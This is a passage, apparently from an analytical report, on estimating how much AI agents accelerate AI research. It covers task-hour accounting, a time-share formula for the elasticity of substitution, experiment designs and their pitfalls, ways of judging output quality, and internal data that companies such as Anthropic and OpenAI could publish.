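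| Meetings, handoffs and review | 15 | 15 | 5 | Partly removed |
| Instructing and checking agents | 0 | 0 | 18 | New |
| Total | 100 | 58 | 51 | |

The middle column, which gives the fixed-task estimate of 1.72, is the hardest to fill in because nobody works that way any more. The team could redo a few tasks from the old list with agents, one at a time. Logs of current agent sessions are no substitute, since they only contain tasks that people chose to hand over.

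Removing 25 of the 58 hours and adding 18 hours of new work gives 51 hours, a speedup of 1.96. An analyst would get 3.03 by counting only the removed steps and 1.32 by counting only the new work.

The last step is to turn the 1.96 into a range and state the assumption behind each end. If the team now skips 12 hours of checking that it will later have to make up in repairs, the speedup is 1.59. If experts judge each new project to be worth 1.2 old ones, the speedup is 2.35. The estimate is then between 1.6 and 2.4, and a reader who doubts either assumption can see what to change.

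Both the old and new task lists matter. Chan and colleagues warn that staff surveys can miss the gain from a task that researchers no longer consider part of their job, and can miss new tasks such as reading agents' logs. Anthropic's automation index includes new tasks but omits any that had disappeared by July 2026, because it is based on that month's records. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from those records and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.

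### Finding the elasticity from time shares

A company that has counted its finished projects can calculate its past speedup without the elasticity of substitution, because hours per project already reflect how people shifted their time. The elasticity is useful when only time shares are available, or for forecasting the effect of a faster agent.

Cunningham's formula infers it from how a task's share of working time changed. If the share was p before AI and is p′ now, and AI makes the task a times faster, then:

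σ = 1 + [logit(p′) − logit(p)] / ln a

Here logit(p) means ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the ratio of time spent on the task to time spent on everything else.

Suppose coding went from 50% of researchers' time to 70% while becoming 5.7 times faster. The logit of coding's share rises from 0 to 0.85 and ln 5.7 is 1.74, so the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1 + 0.85/1.74, or about 1.5. The uplift in value is then 2.86, compared with 1.70 for a fixed-task estimate and 4.29 for uplift on new tasks. If coding's share had instead fallen to 30%, σ would be about 0.5 and the uplift in value 2.00. It therefore helps to know whether coding's share rose or fell, even when the exact figures are rough.

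The formula estimates σ most reliably when the speedup is large. Measuring the new share as 52% instead of 50% changes σ by only 0.05 if the speedup is 5.7, but by 0.84 if it is 1.1. An error in the speedup also affects the results. If coding in the example really became only 3 times faster, σ would be 1.8 and the uplift 1.94.

The formula also treats the whole change in time shares as an effect of AI. Chan and colleagues point out that time shares can change because a company changed its priorities. For example, a manager who orders everyone to write code for a quarter would raise the estimated σ without making code any better at replacing other work. If AI also speeds up the other work, a should be the ratio of the two speedups.

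The formula fails completely when a task disappears, because the task's new share is zero and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. In the model behind the formula, people do less of a task only because it has become slow relative to other work, and no finite difference in speed brings its share to zero. But the team stopped watching runs because short runs made watching unnecessary. Agents hadn't changed the speed of watching, so ln a is also zero. New tasks cause the reverse problem, because their old share is zero.

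The formula can give wrong results even before a task has completely gone. If a task took 10% of the time, became 5.7 times faster and stayed in fixed proportion to everything else, it would still take 1.9%. If it now takes 1%, the formula gives a σ of −0.4, which is impossible. A negative σ is therefore a sign that people are dropping the task and not just finishing it sooner. The remedy is to leave removed, merged and new tasks out of the shares, apply the formula to the rest, and account for the hours spent on the excluded tasks separately.

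### What to randomise

Comparing hours before and after agents arrive can't show that agents caused the difference, because staff, projects and computing power change as well. An experiment can, but experiments are usually too short to capture reorganisation. A study that lasts an afternoon, for example, would miss a team cancelling its weekly meeting three months after agents arrive. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers on AI coding assistants and productivity, found only six long-term studies.

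| Unit of randomisation | What it can detect | Sample size | Contamination | Refusal to work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tasks | Acceleration | Smallest | Code written with AI gets into tasks without it | People hold back the tasks AI helps most |
| Whole projects | Acceleration, and steps merged or removed within a project | Larger, and each project takes weeks | Researchers reuse tools that agents built for other projects | People may hold back whole projects |
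| Teams | Also changes in handoffs and roles | Largest | Teams share code and advice | Severe, because it lasts for months |
| Periods of access for the same team | Reorganisation, if the periods are long | Fewer teams, because each is compared with itself | Tools, code and habits outlast the period with AI | Every team has to give up AI for a time |

METR notes that randomising developers instead of tasks makes an effect harder to detect. As a rough calculation, suppose each person does ten tasks, task times typically differ from the average by a factor of 2.7, and 30% of that variation comes from differences between people. An experiment that randomises tasks would need about 14 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold speedup, while one in which each person uses AI for every task or for none would need about 71. Randomising teams would take even more people, because colleagues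 tend to resemble one another.

*One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) cites a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that found an average gain of 26%, so large trials are possible. But it also notes that nearly all such studies follow individuals with a single assistant, and few examine a person directing a team of agents. If one developer gets AI and her colleagues don't, she still has to attend the same meetings and hand over the same documents, so randomising individuals misses much of what randomising teams would show.

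The company also loses more output from such an experiment when the uplift is larger. If 35 researchers gave up agents for three months and the true uplift was 2, the company would lose half their output, or about 52 person-months of AI-assisted work. METR suggests shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. That should reduce refusals, but people would have no time to reorganise their work.

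Statistical methods can't easily correct for missing data afterwards. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* reanalyses the trial in which developers held back tasks. The speedup across the whole sample was about 6%. Adjusting for the missing tasks and developers raised it to 20%, but the author deliberately chose assumptions that favour high speedups and says that none of the figures is a best guess. The adjustment shows only how much the missing data could matter.

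If people refuse to work without AI, it is better to let everyone keep it and randomise something else. The INSEAD experiment with startups, for example, randomised lessons about reorganisation. An AI company could similarly choose at random which teams get help with rebuilding their workflow this quarter and which get it next quarter. The difference between the two groups would be close to what a fixed-task estimate leaves out.

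Researchers could also compare each new model with the one before it. Fifty tasks that each take about an hour with AI would cost $10,000 per model at $200 an hour, so a company could repeat the study with every release and multiply the gains together. Four gains of 1.2x would give a total of 2.07x. The researchers would need new tasks each time, because old ones leak into training data and people stop doing them. The result could still be too high, since companies train models on the kind of clear, checkable task that is convenient for a test. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) adds that studies with assigned tasks don't show whether developers get more of their actual work done.

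Experiments can also measure an agent's value directly by offering people a choice. Suppose developers can do a job for $100 an hour with an agent or for a higher rate without one, and half of them choose to work without it when the higher rate is $250. The agent is then worth about $150 an hour to the typical developer. But that figure includes how much people dislike working without the agent. One of METR's participants compared going back to the old way of working with walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. A company would learn more about the value of agents in research by letting team leaders trade some of their agents' computing power for extra staff or experiments, because their teams' results would depend on the choice.

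Where no experiment is possible, an estimate can use differences in when groups adopted AI. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) does this for software projects that adopted agents. The comparison includes the effects of reorganisation within a project, but projects that adopt early may have been growing faster anyway. A whole company is the broadest unit to study, but it is only one case. At the company they studied, He and colleagues say, the effects are closer to an upper limit than to an industry average, because the company put no limits on AI use and encouraged staff to experiment.

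### Judging output that has changed

All of these designs need a way to decide whether a project finished with agents is as good as one finished without them.

Experts can rate a mix of old and new projects with names and dates removed. Asking how many old projects they would trade for a new one gives a figure that an estimate can use, unlike a grade out of six. Unlike the graders of the agents' NeurIPS papers, blind raters wouldn't know which work AI had done, unless the style gave it away. Old results can still look obvious because everyone now knows them, and polished writing can hide a weak experiment. Rating 30 old and 30 new projects at two days each would also take 120 days of expert time.

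Counting the results that people later adopt avoids relying on opinion. A method that goes into the next model, or that another team builds on, has passed a more serious test than review. But the evidence arrives months late, and only so many results can be adopted. If a company makes 20 major changes to each new model, that number may stay at 20 however many good candidates its researchers produce, so better research would improve the changes without raising the count.

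For the company as a whole, the obvious measure is progress per unit of computing power. Chan and colleagues define it by the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the requirement halves, efficiency has doubled. This measure includes all the effects of reorganisation on algorithms, however the list of tasks has changed. But it doesn't show whether the best achievable performance has improved, and it can't separate better algorithms from better data or larger training runs.

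Measured efficiency gains depend heavily on the size of the training run. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison between the transformer, the design behind current language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. A company could therefore appear to have made more progress just by training larger models.

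Existing estimates of efficiency growth also differ too much to reveal a moderate research speedup. Cunningham and colleagues list two for the whole training process, one with efficiency growing by a factor of 3.5 a year and the other by a factor of 10. Research that normally produced the first rate would have to go 1.84 times faster to produce the second, and that difference is about as large as the speedup an analyst would be trying to find.

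### Data that companies could publish

Anthropic says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that evidence from inside the companies is needed. Toner and colleagues call the supply of such evidence "patchy" and almost entirely voluntary.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures and judge how practical and how commercially sensitive each would be. Five relate directly to the speedup.

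| Measure | Use in an estimate | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' time by activity | Time shares, including time spent on agents | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Trials of people, AI, and both together | Acceleration of particular tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI output, by level of review | Whether skipped checks lead to repairs | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
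| Computing power by use | How much agents take from experiments | Moderate to high | High |
| Computing power as a share of research spending | Weights for labour and computing power | High | Moderate |

The time records seem to offer the best trade-off, since they are useful and not especially secret. For the most sensitive measures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry. They also warn that automating the last human bottleneck could speed up research dramatically while barely changing the measures.

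Cunningham and colleagues ask for data that would improve their rough calculation of whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. They want companies to publish what they spend on running models for research, how much computing power they use for experiments in each area, and how much they used to train models released since 2024. They also want staff numbers broken down by seniority and by whether people are researchers or engineers. Most ambitiously, they ask for a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. None of this data would show which tasks had disappeared, so it could complement a record of hours per project but not replace it.

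Companies have begun to publish more internal data. Anthropic's September release covered the automation index, the monitoring of agents and how computing power is divided between safety and other research, and Mint reports that the company plans regular updates. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time. Monitoring software flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 of them to people. This suggests that central monitoring takes few human hours per agent, but the figures don't cover the much larger job of checking the quality of the agents' work. OpenAI has published how often people intervene in agents' tasks and how much agent work it runs for each day of human work.

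An outsider would still need the hours per finished project and the list of removed tasks to calculate a speedup from these figures. Anthropic's staff surveys don't make up for this missing data. METR (2026) found that one of these surveys provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research* reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to publish similar measurements. Comparisons will be difficult if each company defines its tasks differently. Chan and colleagues also note that a company might understate its automation to avoid government intervention, and they recommend having outsiders check the figures or collect them using a standard method. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give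 outside evaluators access to its systems and data similar to its employees' access. Evaluators could then mark the tasks themselves in a random sample of old and new projects and publish only the total hours, without revealing what the research was about.
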